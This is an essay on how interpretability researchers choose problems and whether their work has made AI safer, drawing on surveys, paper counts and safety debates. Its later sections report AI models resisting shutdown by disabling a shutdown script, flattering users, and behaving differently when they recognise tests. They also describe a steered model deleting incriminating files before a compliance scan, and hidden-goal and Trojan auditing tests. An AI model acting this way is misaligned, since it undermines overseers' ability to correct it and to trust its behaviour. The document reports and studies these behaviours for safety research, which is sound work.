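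According to the paper's abstract, diseases with promising early genes were 16 percentage points less likely to yield a breakthrough than diseases whose early leads were all poor. The main analysis of all diseases gives a smaller gap of 10.5 points and an average delay of 1.7 years. The gap is 16.5 points only among the quarter of diseases with the fewest researchers.

Diseases with medium-value leads might have no better gene to find, so Hoelzemann and colleagues used an instrument, meaning something that affects which leads scientists find early but should not otherwise affect their later success. Human genes with a counterpart in mice are cheaper to study and first appear in papers 2.6 years earlier on average. The share of these genes that happen to be of medium value varies by disease, and was 7 out of 27 for Tangier disease but 2 out of 23 for Gardner syndrome. The researchers used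 this share to predict which diseases would start with a medium-value lead, and estimated that such a lead lowered the chance of a breakthrough by 60 percentage points.

That figure is probably too large. The comparison group includes diseases for which scientists had already made a breakthrough by 2000, and a disease with many medium-value genes among the convenient ones may also have fewer outstanding genes to discover. But among diseases with a breakthrough by 2019, a medium-value lead was still associated with a longer wait. Scientists also explored 24% fewer new genes a year after finding such a lead, with no sign of a decline beforehand. The evidence that good early leads narrow the search is therefore stronger than any estimate of how long they delay a breakthrough.

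Among the quarter of diseases with the most researchers, the gap was only 4 points. This fits the idea that competition helps, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true gap could be as large as in diseases with fewer researchers.

### Why scientists neglect important genes

Early findings are only one reason scientists keep returning to the same genes. Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, collected 430 properties of human genes and trained a model to predict the number of papers about each gene. A model using just 15 of them predicted almost as well. These 15 include the gene's length, how much RNA various tissues make from it and how well people tolerate mutations in it. Biologists had suspected that all 15 affect how easy a gene is to study with traditional methods.

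The model's ranking had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match. This rose to 0.87 when the team added the number of papers about related genes in other organisms. Past research also mattered, as the genes that scientists had written about by 1991 were 16% of all genes but accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015.

The most-studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least-studied to show signs of biological importance, such as a link to human traits in surveys of the whole genome, but they received about 13 times as much attention. Funding followed the same pattern. Adding thousands of known links between genes and diseases barely improved the team's predictions of how much the US National Institutes of Health spent on each gene.

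Hoelzemann and colleagues recommend that funders pay for "floodlights", meaning data that cover a whole area instead of a few promising spots. Biology already has such data, from experiments that measure thousands of genes at once. Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, checked what researchers did with the results. In 148 studies of gene activity, 18,295 genes showed a significant change, but the titles and abstracts mentioned only 161 of them, which were much better studied than the rest. Across four kinds of experiment, the best yes-or-no predictor of a mention was whether a shared catalogue offered a plasmid (a ready-made piece of DNA) for working with the gene.

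Fear of being ignored doesn't seem to justify this caution, since papers about less popular genes generally attracted more citations. For the large-scale experiments, Richardson and colleagues found no clear gain or loss in citations. Broad data may therefore do little to change which problems researchers choose unless they also have the tools to follow up an unfamiliar result.

### Which models interpretability researchers use

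In interpretability, the counterpart of a convenient gene is a model that takes little compute to run and comes with working code. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is the best-known example. Its small size helps explain its appeal. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (2025) divides each model into components to look for circuits, which leaves 32,491 connections to consider in GPT-2 Small and about 1.6 million in Llama-2, a model with 6.5 billion parameters.

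Earlier work also draws researchers to particular problems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the field from visualising image networks, to finding circuits in small language models and studying arithmetic in toy ones, to extracting features from models with billions of parameters. The survey comes with code notebooks that reproduce key findings, so a newcomer can start from a result that already works. The software library TransformerLens likewise supplies models whose activations are easy to read and change.

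*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) examined 184 interpretability papers and recorded the largest open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) used in each. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, on which guessing scores 25%. Stronger open-weight models were available by then, so a shortage of models can't fully explain this. The paper suggests that engineering difficulties and limited computing infrastructure also play a part. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues had built a service to overcome those barriers, so they had some interest in finding them. Their count ends in 2024.

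Research on what language models know about syntax shows how long a convenient model can stay in use. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 papers on the topic. BERT, which Google introduced in 2018, accounted for 30% of the results, and BERT together with its variants for 58%. The review attributes this partly to BERT's early availability. Researchers also favoured kinds of grammar, such as parts of speech, that are "relatively easy to get at" with existing tools.

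Researchers' habits do change, though. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) audited 74,029 papers on language technology, a much wider field than interpretability. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters made up 44% of mentions of open-weight models of known size. These models are small by current standards but more than 50 times the size of GPT-2 Small.

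Academic papers that test what models can do also lag behind the best available models, even though such tests often require only paid access to a company's model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that, on an index of overall capability, the gap between the best model and those tested in these papers grew from 7.6 points in April 2023 to 22.5 in April 2026. Some of interpretability's lag may therefore come from the pace of AI development and the time it takes to publish, rather than from attachment to old tools.

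Outside researchers usually need open-weight models, whereas using a very small model is more often a choice. A company that sells access to a closed model usually returns only its outputs, so outsiders can't read or alter the model's activations. *Modelpedia* (2026) catalogues 1,026 findings about models from papers at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Most of the findings that involved changing something inside a model came from open models.

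### A higher standard for artificial settings

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, advises researchers who are following their curiosity to start in settings that resemble future AI systems, such as models that reason at length or real cases of deception. It leaves out three common settings: toy models (tiny networks trained on artificial tasks), very small language models such as GPT-2 Small, and constructed model organisms (models deliberately trained to misbehave). The team thinks these settings are so artificial that researchers can easily end up studying quirks that don't appear anywhere else.

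The team doesn't rule such projects out, but it wants a stronger justification for them. The researcher should have a convincing North Star (the team's name for an intermediate safety goal) and a convincing proxy task (a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress toward that goal).

A model organism can meet this standard. In one of the team's examples, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal, and others who don't know the goal try to discover it. Because the first group knows the answer, it can tell whether a method works. It is harder to set up such a test with GPT-2 Small, which is too weak to scheme or to recognise that someone is testing it. A researcher could still use it to develop a method, but would have to show that the method also works on a model capable of such behaviour.

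The team also argues that new settings have more easy discoveries left, and that it is much easier to have a large impact working on reasoning models than on sparse autoencoders. Whether sparse autoencoders are useful is a separate question. The team's argument is a reason for caution about published feature dictionaries. Researchers can use them without training their own, but this also makes it easier for more people to enter an area that is already crowded.

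### The case for a shared object

Biologists have spent more than a century studying fruit flies, and much of what they learned turned out to apply to people. Stoeger and colleagues found evidence of this in papers that reported new human genes, which were unusually likely to cite research on the genes of other species. Mice accounted for 37% of those citations and fruit flies for 22%. But they also found that human genes with no close relatives in such organisms remained much less studied.

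A shared model offers similar advantages. If one team reports a circuit in GPT-2 Small, other teams can check the result on the same weights and build on it. Closed models are less dependable. An audit by Dong and colleagues included 20,575 papers that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. About a third of them used a model that the company had since shut down, so nobody can rerun those experiments through an official service.

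Cost also limits which models researchers can study. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that a model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory on specialised chips just to run. A student without that equipment may be able to study only small models. The group's service, NDIF, reduces the cost by keeping large open models loaded on shared machines, where researchers can send experiments written on their own computers. Researchers can also use models of intermediate size, such as the open Qwen models included in FAR.AI's tests for hidden goals and sabotage.

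These are good reasons to use a convenient model, but they don't show that the results will hold for other models. Fruit fly research helped explain human biology because flies and humans inherited many of the same genes from a common ancestor. Language models often share a general design, but *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that the field has no coherent account of when a claim about one model's circuits should hold for another. The paper also reports encouraging evidence that some training milestones appear in a similar order across models, with slight differences in timing. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) adds that most mechanistic work explains a single task in a single model.

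### How to tell a standard object from a streetlight

Researchers could test how well results transfer by writing down what a finding in GPT-2 Small implies about a larger model before they examine that model, then publishing the outcome whether or not the prediction held. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) is a partial example. It repeats, on Llama 3.1 8B, a study of GPT-2 Small and the 6.9-billion-parameter model Pythia. Many such tests would show which kinds of finding usually carry over. If few do, convenience would be a poor reason to keep studying GPT-2 Small.

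A history of useful methods would provide different evidence. Someone could trace where researchers first developed the tools that auditors now use on the most capable models, much as Stoeger and colleagues traced citations from human genes to flies. If many of the tools came from work on small models, that work would have been worthwhile even if few of its specific findings held for other models. Google DeepMind makes the related point that work on models far from future systems contributes to safety mostly by showing which methods are reliable.

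It would also help to see what researchers do when a service makes larger models as easy to use as GPT-2 Small. If they switch, expense and engineering work were probably holding them back. If they stay with GPT-2 Small and their results still don't transfer, habit is a more likely explanation. Hoelzemann and colleagues counted how many new genes scientists explored before and after a promising discovery. Someone could similarly count the different questions that interpretability papers address before and after the release of a code library or feature dictionary. Counting only the papers would not be enough, because a popular tool could increase their number while reducing the variety of questions.

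## What do interpretability researchers work on, and why?

Interpretability researchers leave a public record of their choices in papers, preprints and blog posts. Other researchers have classified hundreds of these papers, surveyed people who use them and estimated how many people work on each topic. We therefore know fairly well what the field produces, but much less well why researchers picked those questions.

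### Explainability and safety

Much of the evidence covers explainable AI, a larger field that tries to justify a model's outputs to the people who rely on them. A common method, feature attribution, scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. A radiologist might use it to see which areas of a scan led a model to report a tumour. A method that helps a radiologist decide whether to trust one diagnosis may be no use to an auditor who is looking for hidden goals and wants to know how a model will behave when nobody is checking.

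Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, describe how mechanistic interpretability developed separately from the rest of the field. Its researchers published much of their early work on blogs and forums, while academics in language technology developed their own ways to study language models. When the two groups met, many of the academics complained that the mechanistic researchers were rediscovering existing methods. Language researchers had used probes, for instance, long before mechanistic researchers adopted them. According to Barez and colleagues, these communities have increasingly converged under the name "mechanistic interpretability". Readers can therefore no longer tell from the name whether a paper's authors had safety in mind.

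Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications. They found 4 works from 2014 and 960 from 2024 for the phrase "interpretable machine learning", but only 23 from 2024 for "mechanistic interpretability" combined with "machine learning". These counts exaggerate the difference in size between the two fields, since the database leaves out blog posts and many people study a model's internals without using the word "mechanistic". Still, a statistic about explainability as a whole may be weak evidence about the smaller group working on safety.

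### What explainability papers contribute

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) carried out the largest recent analysis in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML. They searched the abstracts of papers from six meetings of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR between 2023 and 2025 for words such as "interpretability" and "explainable". A language model then picked out 617 papers as mainly about explaining machine learning models and answered 20 yes-or-no questions about what each one claimed.

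To check the model's answers, the researchers answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with it 88% of the time. With so few checks, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from 70% to 96%. Errors matter most for the rarer features. If the model wrongly credited 5% of papers with a user study, nearly half of the user studies it reported would not exist.

The model classified 77% of the papers as mainly contributing a new method. Only 11% claimed to give a formal definition of interpretability or explainability, and 11% claimed to include a study with human users. Many more, 56%, checked whether an explanation matches what the model being explained does.

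Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that researchers are building methods before settling what the methods should achieve. One objection is that deep learning also developed with theory far behind practice. They reply that deep learning researchers could see their models making better predictions, whereas explainability researchers have no comparably clear sign of progress. For example, a new dictionary of features might be larger than the last one without helping anyone find a dangerous behaviour.

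Publication incentives may explain part of the preference for new methods. Orgad and colleagues argue that conferences accept interpretability papers for their novelty without asking for a demonstrated use, and that reviewers may dismiss practical work as "merely engineering". They don't measure this, but the 617 papers had all passed review, so the 77% reflects reviewers' preferences as well as authors'.

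### Why claimed impact is not use

According to Moshkovitz and colleagues, 76% of the papers "demonstrate or discuss" some concrete downstream impact. This is compatible with their complaint that explanations rarely affect real work, because the language model had to decide whether a paper claimed to demonstrate an impact through experiments, not whether it had affected real work. The question gave debugging a model, improving its performance and identifying spurious correlations (patterns that happen to predict the right answer in the training data but have nothing to do with the task) as examples of impact.

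Suppose researchers find that an image classifier recognises a disease from a hospital's stamp in the corner of each scan. They remove the stamp, retrain the classifier and report that it now works better at other hospitals. Their paper would count toward the 76% even if no hospital ever used the method, and so would a paper about making a chatbot slightly more accurate. Only 11% of the papers claimed a user study, so at least 65% claimed an impact without testing the method on the people it was meant to help. Some of those methods may not have needed such a test, because a developer can measure a drop in a model's error rate directly.

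Orgad and colleagues report that reviewers for a 2025 ICML workshop on actionable interpretability flagged 21.8% of submissions as insufficiently actionable. The share could be higher among interpretability papers in general, since people who submit to such a workshop presumably think their work is actionable. But the figure counts every paper that at least one reviewer flagged.

None of the 20 questions was about safety, so the closest available guide is each paper's topic. About 31% of the papers were mainly about concepts inside models, including work on sparse autoencoders, and 19% were mainly about mechanistic interpretability, with some papers in both groups. The mechanistic share grew from one year's meeting to the next at all three conferences, from 18% to 23% at NeurIPS, from 8% to 17% at ICML and from 20% to 30% at ICLR. The language model classified half of all the papers as mainly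 about models designed to be interpretable from the start, so the overall percentages cover more than research on existing language models.

### How people choose their methods

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed people who had worked with explainability methods. They report results for 34 researchers and practitioners and exclude nine others who used only models interpretable by design. Each described a recent project and could give several reasons for choosing a method. Eighteen people (52.9%) said the method was easy to implement or well documented, 16 (47.1%) said it was popular, and 10 (29.4%) said that rigorous research supported it.

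The sample isn't typical of safety research: 24 of the 34 people had used feature attribution, and four had used mechanistic interpretability. Their most common goals were understanding patterns in data, increasing trust, and debugging or improving models, but only eight more people chose the most common goal than the least common. None of the goals in the published results was specifically about dangerous behaviour.

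The respondents were also explaining how they chose a method rather than a problem. An engineer who needs to know why a model fails on certain scans may be right to start with the best-documented tool. Convenience is more worrying when researchers choose a tool first and then look for something to do with it. Biologists seem to do this with convenient genes, but the survey didn't ask whether respondents had started with a question or a tool.

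Most respondents were satisfied with their choice. Fifteen said the method had helped significantly and 11 said it had helped moderately. But 15 also said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight either had not checked whether their explanations matched the model's behaviour or had assumed that they did. A wrong explanation can still feel helpful, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that the methods worked.

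### Who uses interpretability research

In an earlier study, Mosbach and colleagues looked at the field from the outside, using a citation network built from papers published between 2018 and 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two main conferences on language technology. Papers in the interpretability and analysis track rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, the fastest growth of any track that had existed throughout. A randomly chosen interpretability paper from the 2023 conferences had a 57% chance of having more citations than a randomly chosen machine translation paper, a measure that a few famous papers can't distort.

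Mosbach and colleagues examined 456 papers from outside the subfield that drew heavily on one of its ten most-cited papers. More than a third proposed new methods, which Mosbach and colleagues see as concrete evidence against the claim that interpretability never improves models. But Orgad and colleagues conclude from the same study that the influence is mostly conceptual, and that few citations credit interpretability with changing how anyone trains, designs or evaluates a model. Both can be right, because a minority of papers can turn findings into methods while most mention them only as background. Among the 50 most-cited papers outside the subfield, 28 did not draw heavily on any interpretability work.

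The study also counts almost any paper that aims at a deeper understanding of language technology as part of the subfield. For example, some of the new methods reduce bias in models and build on datasets that test for stereotypes. Such a dataset can be very useful without providing any information about a model's internals. The evidence of influence is therefore stronger for the analysis of models in general than for the study of weights and activations.

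In 2024, Mosbach and colleagues surveyed 138 people in language technology, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. All but five thought interpretability was important. Most believed that progress in language technology over the previous five years would have been slower without it, but not impossible. People who worked on interpretability rated its contribution lower than outsiders did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that insiders may be judging the average paper, while outsiders mostly read the best-known ones.

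A quarter of the respondents who said what they found lacking wanted a bigger picture or a more unified understanding, and one thought researchers should be "climbing the right hill" instead of studying interesting individual behaviours. The next most common complaints were that the work wasn't useful in practice, didn't improve models and didn't lead to action. One answer in ten mentioned the lack of agreement on which methods are reliable. These are opinions about what would help language technology, and 41% of the people who gave them were PhD students. The study also left out machine learning conferences and the blogs where much mechanistic work first appears, so it may have missed a good deal of the research that safety teams read.

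### How many people work on each strand

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) gives the most detailed breakdown of safety-motivated interpretability work. It estimates the number of full-time-equivalent staff working on each strand, and lists papers and posts from the year to November 2025.

| Strand | What researchers do | Estimated staff | Works listed |
|---|---|---|---|
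| Reverse engineering | Work out the circuits and algorithms inside a model | 100–200 | 33 |
| Sparse coding | Split activations into features, often with SAEs | 50–100 | 44 |
| Monitoring concepts | Find signals for concepts such as refusal and watch for them | 50–100 | 11 |
| Activation engineering | Change behaviour by altering activations | 20–100 | 15 |
| Data attribution | Trace behaviour back to training examples | 30–60 | 12 |
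| Pragmatic interpretability | Tackle specific safety problems with simple tools | 30–60 | 3 |
| Other interpretability | Try approaches that fit no other strand | 30–60 | 19 |
| Learning dynamics | Study how structure forms during training | 10–50 | 14 |
| Representation geometry | Study the shape of a model's internal representations | 10–50 | 13 |
| Lie and deception detectors | Detect false or deceptive statements | 10–50 | 11 |
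| Extracting latent knowledge | Recover what a model knows but doesn't say | 20–40 | 9 |
| Model diffing | Compare a model before and after further training | 10–30 | 9 |
| Causal abstraction | Test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm | 10–30 | 3 |
| Human inductive biases | Look for links between human and machine learning | 4 | 6 |

Reverse engineering and sparse coding have the longest lists of work, and the lowest staff estimate for reverse engineering is twice the highest for lie detectors. That gap is probably too large to come from rough guessing alone. Smaller differences mean little, because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and don't explain how they estimated staff. The same person can appear in several strands, so adding up the rows would overstate the total. The entries for pragmatic and other interpretability share the same range and the same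 ten example names, so the reviewers may have copied one estimate from the other.

A strand's name is also a poor guide to how relevant its work is to safety. Someone in reverse engineering might be studying how a model conceals a goal or how it adds two numbers. Moving people from the first row to the lie detection row would not necessarily make their research questions more useful for safety.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a post from September 2025, puts the number of full-time staff in technical AI safety at about 600. The ten organisations it labels as working on interpretability employ 122 of them, about a fifth. Anthropic accounts for 40 and Goodfire, an interpretability company, for 29. Six of the ten date from 2024.

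These numbers are also guesses, based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. The post gives each organisation a single label, so all 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability staff, while Google DeepMind's 30 count as miscellaneous safety staff even though the company has a well-known interpretability team. The post also covers only a few university groups, which may be why its total for interpretability is close to the bottom of Arb Research's range for reverse engineering alone.

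The table's categories may already be out of date. In late 2026, Barez and colleagues sorted mechanistic interpretability into six orientations. Four have rough equivalents in the table: the pragmatic, ambitious and developmental approaches, and the study of what causes a model's behaviour. The table has no separate row for the other two, which are introspective interpretability, in which models explain themselves, and automated interpretability, in which AI systems do some of the research.

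### Papers have multiplied faster than safety staff

*A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) counts interpretability papers by searching arXiv for terms such as "mechanistic interpretability", "sparse autoencoders" and "probing". The number of matching papers rose from about 34 in 2020 to 69 in 2021 and 657 in 2025, growing by about 80% a year on average. Its author left out "interpretability" on its own because that term matched nearly all of general machine learning.

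The number of technical safety staff grew much more slowly than the number of papers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates staff growth of 21% a year, but its model assumes that every organisation has always been as large as it is now, so it overestimates early staff numbers and underestimates growth. The author's earlier estimate of 300 staff in 2022 would imply growth of about 26% a year, which is still far slower than for papers.

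The number of interpretability papers may have grown partly because interpretability teams grew faster than safety teams in general, each researcher now writes more papers, or some authors started using fashionable terms for work they were already doing. But much of the growth probably came from academics, students and others outside the organisations in the headcount. If so, the field's choice of problems increasingly depends on people whose employers don't ask them for a theory of impact. They may have good safety reasons for their choices, but a count of papers can't show that.

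### The question nobody has asked

No published study appears to have asked interpretability researchers how they pick their problems. The survey by Mosbach and colleagues comes closest. Among respondents who worked on interpretability, 91% said interpretability research gave them ideas for their own work, compared with 60% of the others. This is consistent with researchers getting new questions from the field's earlier papers. But respondents could give more than one answer, and Mosbach and colleagues did not ask which ideas they pursued.

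Some respondents volunteered a motive when they objected to judging interpretability by its usefulness at all. One wrote, "It's cool! That's enough for me." Mosbach and colleagues say that this view came up several times, but they don't report how often, so we can't tell whether curiosity or a taste for elegant methods is a common reason for choosing a problem.

Other evidence about motives is indirect. Many papers mention safety in their introductions, but authors write introductions after choosing the problem, and partly to persuade reviewers. Headcounts depend on the positions available as well as on researchers' preferences. MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, deliberately reduced the share of its early 2025 projects that were about interpretability, so a fall in the number of new interpretability researchers that year would not have shown that fewer people wanted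 to work in the field.

*Optimists at Heart* (2022) surveyed researchers in a neighbouring field, AI for games, about why they do their research. The team contacted 114 first authors from two conferences and received 27 responses, which they advise readers to treat as anecdotal. A similar survey of interpretability researchers could start from a much larger pool. It would be more informative if it asked about a specific recent project, including which alternatives the researcher had considered and why they had dropped them. It would be better still to ask when a project begins, before its success or failure can affect the researcher's memory of why they chose it.

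A survey could also avoid asking researchers for their reasons by adapting the ratings that Bao, Wu and colleagues collected in other fields. Interpretability researchers could rate possible projects for safety relevance, feasibility, novelty, chance of publication and their own willingness to pursue them. If feasibility predicted willingness much better than safety relevance did, that would be the first direct evidence that researchers in the field prefer questions they can answer to questions that matter for safety.

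## Has interpretability helped make AI safer?

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) defends interpretability against most of its critics but concedes that it had not yet come close to making AI safer. His example is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that began flattering users to an extreme degree in 2025. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, traced its causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit or a suspicious activation that helped.

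That was in August 2025, and Anthropic has since published several cases in which researchers learned something about a model's safety from its activations. Critics had already given reasons to expect such cases to be rare or to matter little.

### Simpler ways to catch deception

In the 2023 critique of Nanda's list, Segerie argued that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. The main example is deception. If a company announced that it had caught a language model deceiving people, Segerie would expect ordinary prompting to have exposed it. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and this "chain of thought" is much easier to read than activations.

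Segerie also doubted that auditors could show a model is safe by listing its features and looking for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to guns doesn't make a model dangerous, and harmless features can combine to do harm. Even a complete list might not reveal that a model behaves well only because it is being watched, since the model may not be thinking about what it would do unobserved. At one 2023 training programme for safety researchers, 14 of the 16 projects were about interpretability. Segerie thought many newcomers would do more good working on other problems, such as adversarial attacks or the technical side of AI regulation.

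Amodei replies that behaviour is least trustworthy in cases of deception. Asking a model whether it is deceptive is like asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may reveal something, but nobody should rely on them. Orgad and colleagues go further, arguing that without interpretability nobody can fully establish that a model is aligned, because alignment concerns what the model is optimising for.

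In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) says he used to find this kind of argument convincing but now thinks it applies a double standard. A deceptive model may find it harder to fake its activations than its words, but the tools for reading activations make serious errors too. Nanda doubts that either approach will give something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe caused by an AI far more capable than people. Less reliable tools can still help with the weaker systems that come first, especially if they fail in different cases from other safeguards.

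A mediocre interpretability tool can be worth having if it catches deceptive models that other methods miss, so its accuracy alone doesn't determine its value. Suppose that reading transcripts misses 20 of every 100 deceptive models and a probe misses 50. If their failures are unrelated, the two together miss only 10. If the probe misses all the models that transcript reading misses, the two together still miss 20, and the probe adds nothing.

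Google DeepMind's interpretability team provided a good example for Segerie's side. The team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro maths problems and warned it that it would be shut down before it finished them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. According to Google DeepMind, the researchers read the model's chain of thought and saw that it was confused about whether finishing the problems took priority over being shut down. When they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied. Nanda, who leads the team, told the podcast host Wiblin that this was "slightly embarrassing" for the fancier techniques. The explanation may not apply to every model, since another group found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

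Evidence that a model is deceptive also has to persuade other people, and in the comments on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a researcher who works on controlling untrusted AI doubts that evidence from activations would. A transcript of a model deleting files is easier to explain to a chief executive than a list of active features.

### A shortage of engineering tests

Stephen Casper, who studies interpretability at MIT, wants researchers to judge the field by whether it helps engineers find and fix faults. He told Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, that the field was not reliably producing tools for this. Since about 2017, researchers had been promising that basic understanding would prove useful, but Casper saw no particularly remarkable progress toward that goal.

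Casper prefers tests that use Trojans. Someone trains a model to misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger, and researchers then see whether an interpretability tool helps people find that trigger. Ordinary testing would probably miss the trigger, just as it might miss a model that waits for a good moment to deceive. As with a planted hidden goal, researchers can check the tool against a known answer. Without such tests, they can explore a network for years before anyone learns whether their findings are useful.

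Potts agrees that the field needs more concrete successes but thinks engineering still needs theory. Epidemiologists, for example, need genetics, and structural engineers need models of wind. Casper also sees a place for basic research, but argues that safety-minded researchers were doing too much of it relative to practical work. They disagree mostly about how much of each to do, and the field's failure to produce better tools after several years is a reason to side with Casper.

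### Systems too complex to explain

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make a more general objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They don't expect researchers to explain large neural networks by tracing each part, because the networks' behaviour depends on huge numbers of weak connections. Similarly, meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and psychologists don't explain people by adding up the contribution of every neuron.

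They support this with an argument about compression. A modern model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph of explanation in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. A short explanation therefore has to leave things out, and tends to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

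In a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, researchers worked for months to identify a group of components that seemed to perform one task. These components did less well when the task's format changed slightly. In another study, a neuron in BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern until researchers tried a different set of sentences.

Potts answers that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things, and neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Nanda similarly told Wiblin that researchers can rerun a network with one part changed and everything else the same, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. These are good reasons to expect faster experiments, but they don't show that the eventual explanation will be short enough to use.

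But an auditor may not need to explain the whole model. Whether a model recognises a test could have a simple answer even if most of its workings have no simple explanation. An answer that holds for nearly every input can still fail on an unusual input that matters.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also support some work on internals. They recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop. It looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them, much as researchers do with steering vectors. They argue against starting with neurons and circuits, and that argument applies much less to probes or steering.

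Amodei is more hopeful about the ambitious version. In 2025, he bet that within five to ten years interpretability would work like an MRI scan, diagnosing problems even in very advanced models. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

### Findings that make models more capable

Researchers who understand a model better can also make it more powerful. Anthropic's researchers discovered induction heads, components that help a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Mckernon and Shovelain's *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* cites a report that two papers on improving AI capabilities named this discovery as a core motivation, which those papers' authors confirmed. Potts, by contrast, counts the discovery as a success because it led to better state space models, an alternative to the usual design for language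 models.

Segerie thought that such discoveries would usually help capabilities more than safety, because developers have clear measures of performance but not of safety. Mckernon and Shovelain suggest that researchers move to less risky topics or share sensitive findings with only a few people. They think studying a model's values is safer than studying its plans, because developers could use what they learn about its planning to improve it. They also worry more about explanations made for AI systems than about those made for people, because an AI might use them to improve itself. That concern applies to automated interpretability, which has since become an established part of the field.

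This advice can conflict with choosing problems that matter for safety. Nanda's analysis of modular arithmetic, their example of work that is unlikely to help capabilities, is also unlikely to change any safety decision. A researcher who cared only about avoiding help to capabilities would often choose peripheral problems.

If safety researchers leave the field, companies still have commercial reasons to continue the research and may be less careful with it. Mckernon and Shovelain suspect that this matters little, since commercially minded researchers probably already far outnumber those concerned with safety. Potts, by contrast, wants the field to do more to improve models and to depend less on safety. Nobody in this debate estimates how much faster AI has advanced because of interpretability, so the size of the risk is largely a guess.

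### The auditing game

Amodei acknowledged in 2025 that a gap remained between finding features and circuits and using them to reduce risk. To help close it, Anthropic ran an auditing game. A red team gave a model a hidden goal through additional training. Several blue teams, with different levels of access to the model and its training data, then tried to work out what was wrong with it.

More than one blue team succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Google DeepMind counts extracting a hidden goal among the tasks that sparse autoencoders have proved useful for. But it also notes that researchers in the game had a dataset containing a small fraction of obviously suspicious documents, which had been used to instil the goal. Some solutions therefore amounted to a sophisticated search for suspicious text.

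A company that owns a model's training data should search it when auditing the model. But a model might also acquire a bad goal from the way its training rewards it, even if no document describes that goal. Google DeepMind thinks the game taught researchers something about finding hidden goals, but doubts that the same search would work on a model that developed one naturally.

A fairer test of interpretability would give one team the weights without the data and another the data without the weights. It would also include some models without flaws. The blue teams knew there was a flaw to find, but a company's auditors usually don't know whether there is one. A method that always finds something suspicious would do well in the game but badly in practice. The game shows that people can use a model's internals to help find a planted goal, but it is much weaker evidence that they needed the internals.

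### Steering a model that recognised its tests

The most detailed example from a real release is in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025). Before release, Anthropic gave the model 100 invented scenarios that tempted it to do something wrong, such as destroying evidence against itself. It took a misaligned action in none of them, compared with about 11% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4. But in more than 80% of them, it also remarked that the scenario looked like a test, so its perfect score might have come from better values or from being better at guessing that it was being tested.

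The researchers first compared the final model with a version from earlier in its training. They used a sparse autoencoder to see which features had become more active on tests of misalignment. Several of the features whose activity increased most were associated with fake or fictional content.

They then collected 14 vectors that might represent awareness of being tested. Ten were features from the sparse autoencoder. To make the other four, they gave the model pairs of contrasting prompts and subtracted the activations for one prompt from those for the other. In one pair, the first prompt described what followed as a fictional scenario and the second described it as real. Subtracting such a vector from the model's activations throughout the text should make the model treat the scenario as less like a test.

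Every vector made the model mention testing less often, and some also made it misbehave. Most left the rate of misaligned actions at zero or raised it to between 1% and 5%, while the most effective raised it to 8–9%. When the researchers repeated the experiment with ten randomly chosen features at the same strength, they saw no misaligned actions, so disturbing the model was not enough on its own to cause misbehaviour.

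In one scenario, the model worked for a company that had been sharing confidential techniques with students, and it could delete the incriminating files before a compliance scan. It normally refused and didn't mention a test. When the researchers suppressed a vector representing the difference between being tested and having a conversation, the model deleted the files. This suggests that unspoken awareness of the test may have influenced its original refusal. But the steered model didn't discuss the deletion beforehand, and Anthropic points out that steering may have impaired its reasoning.

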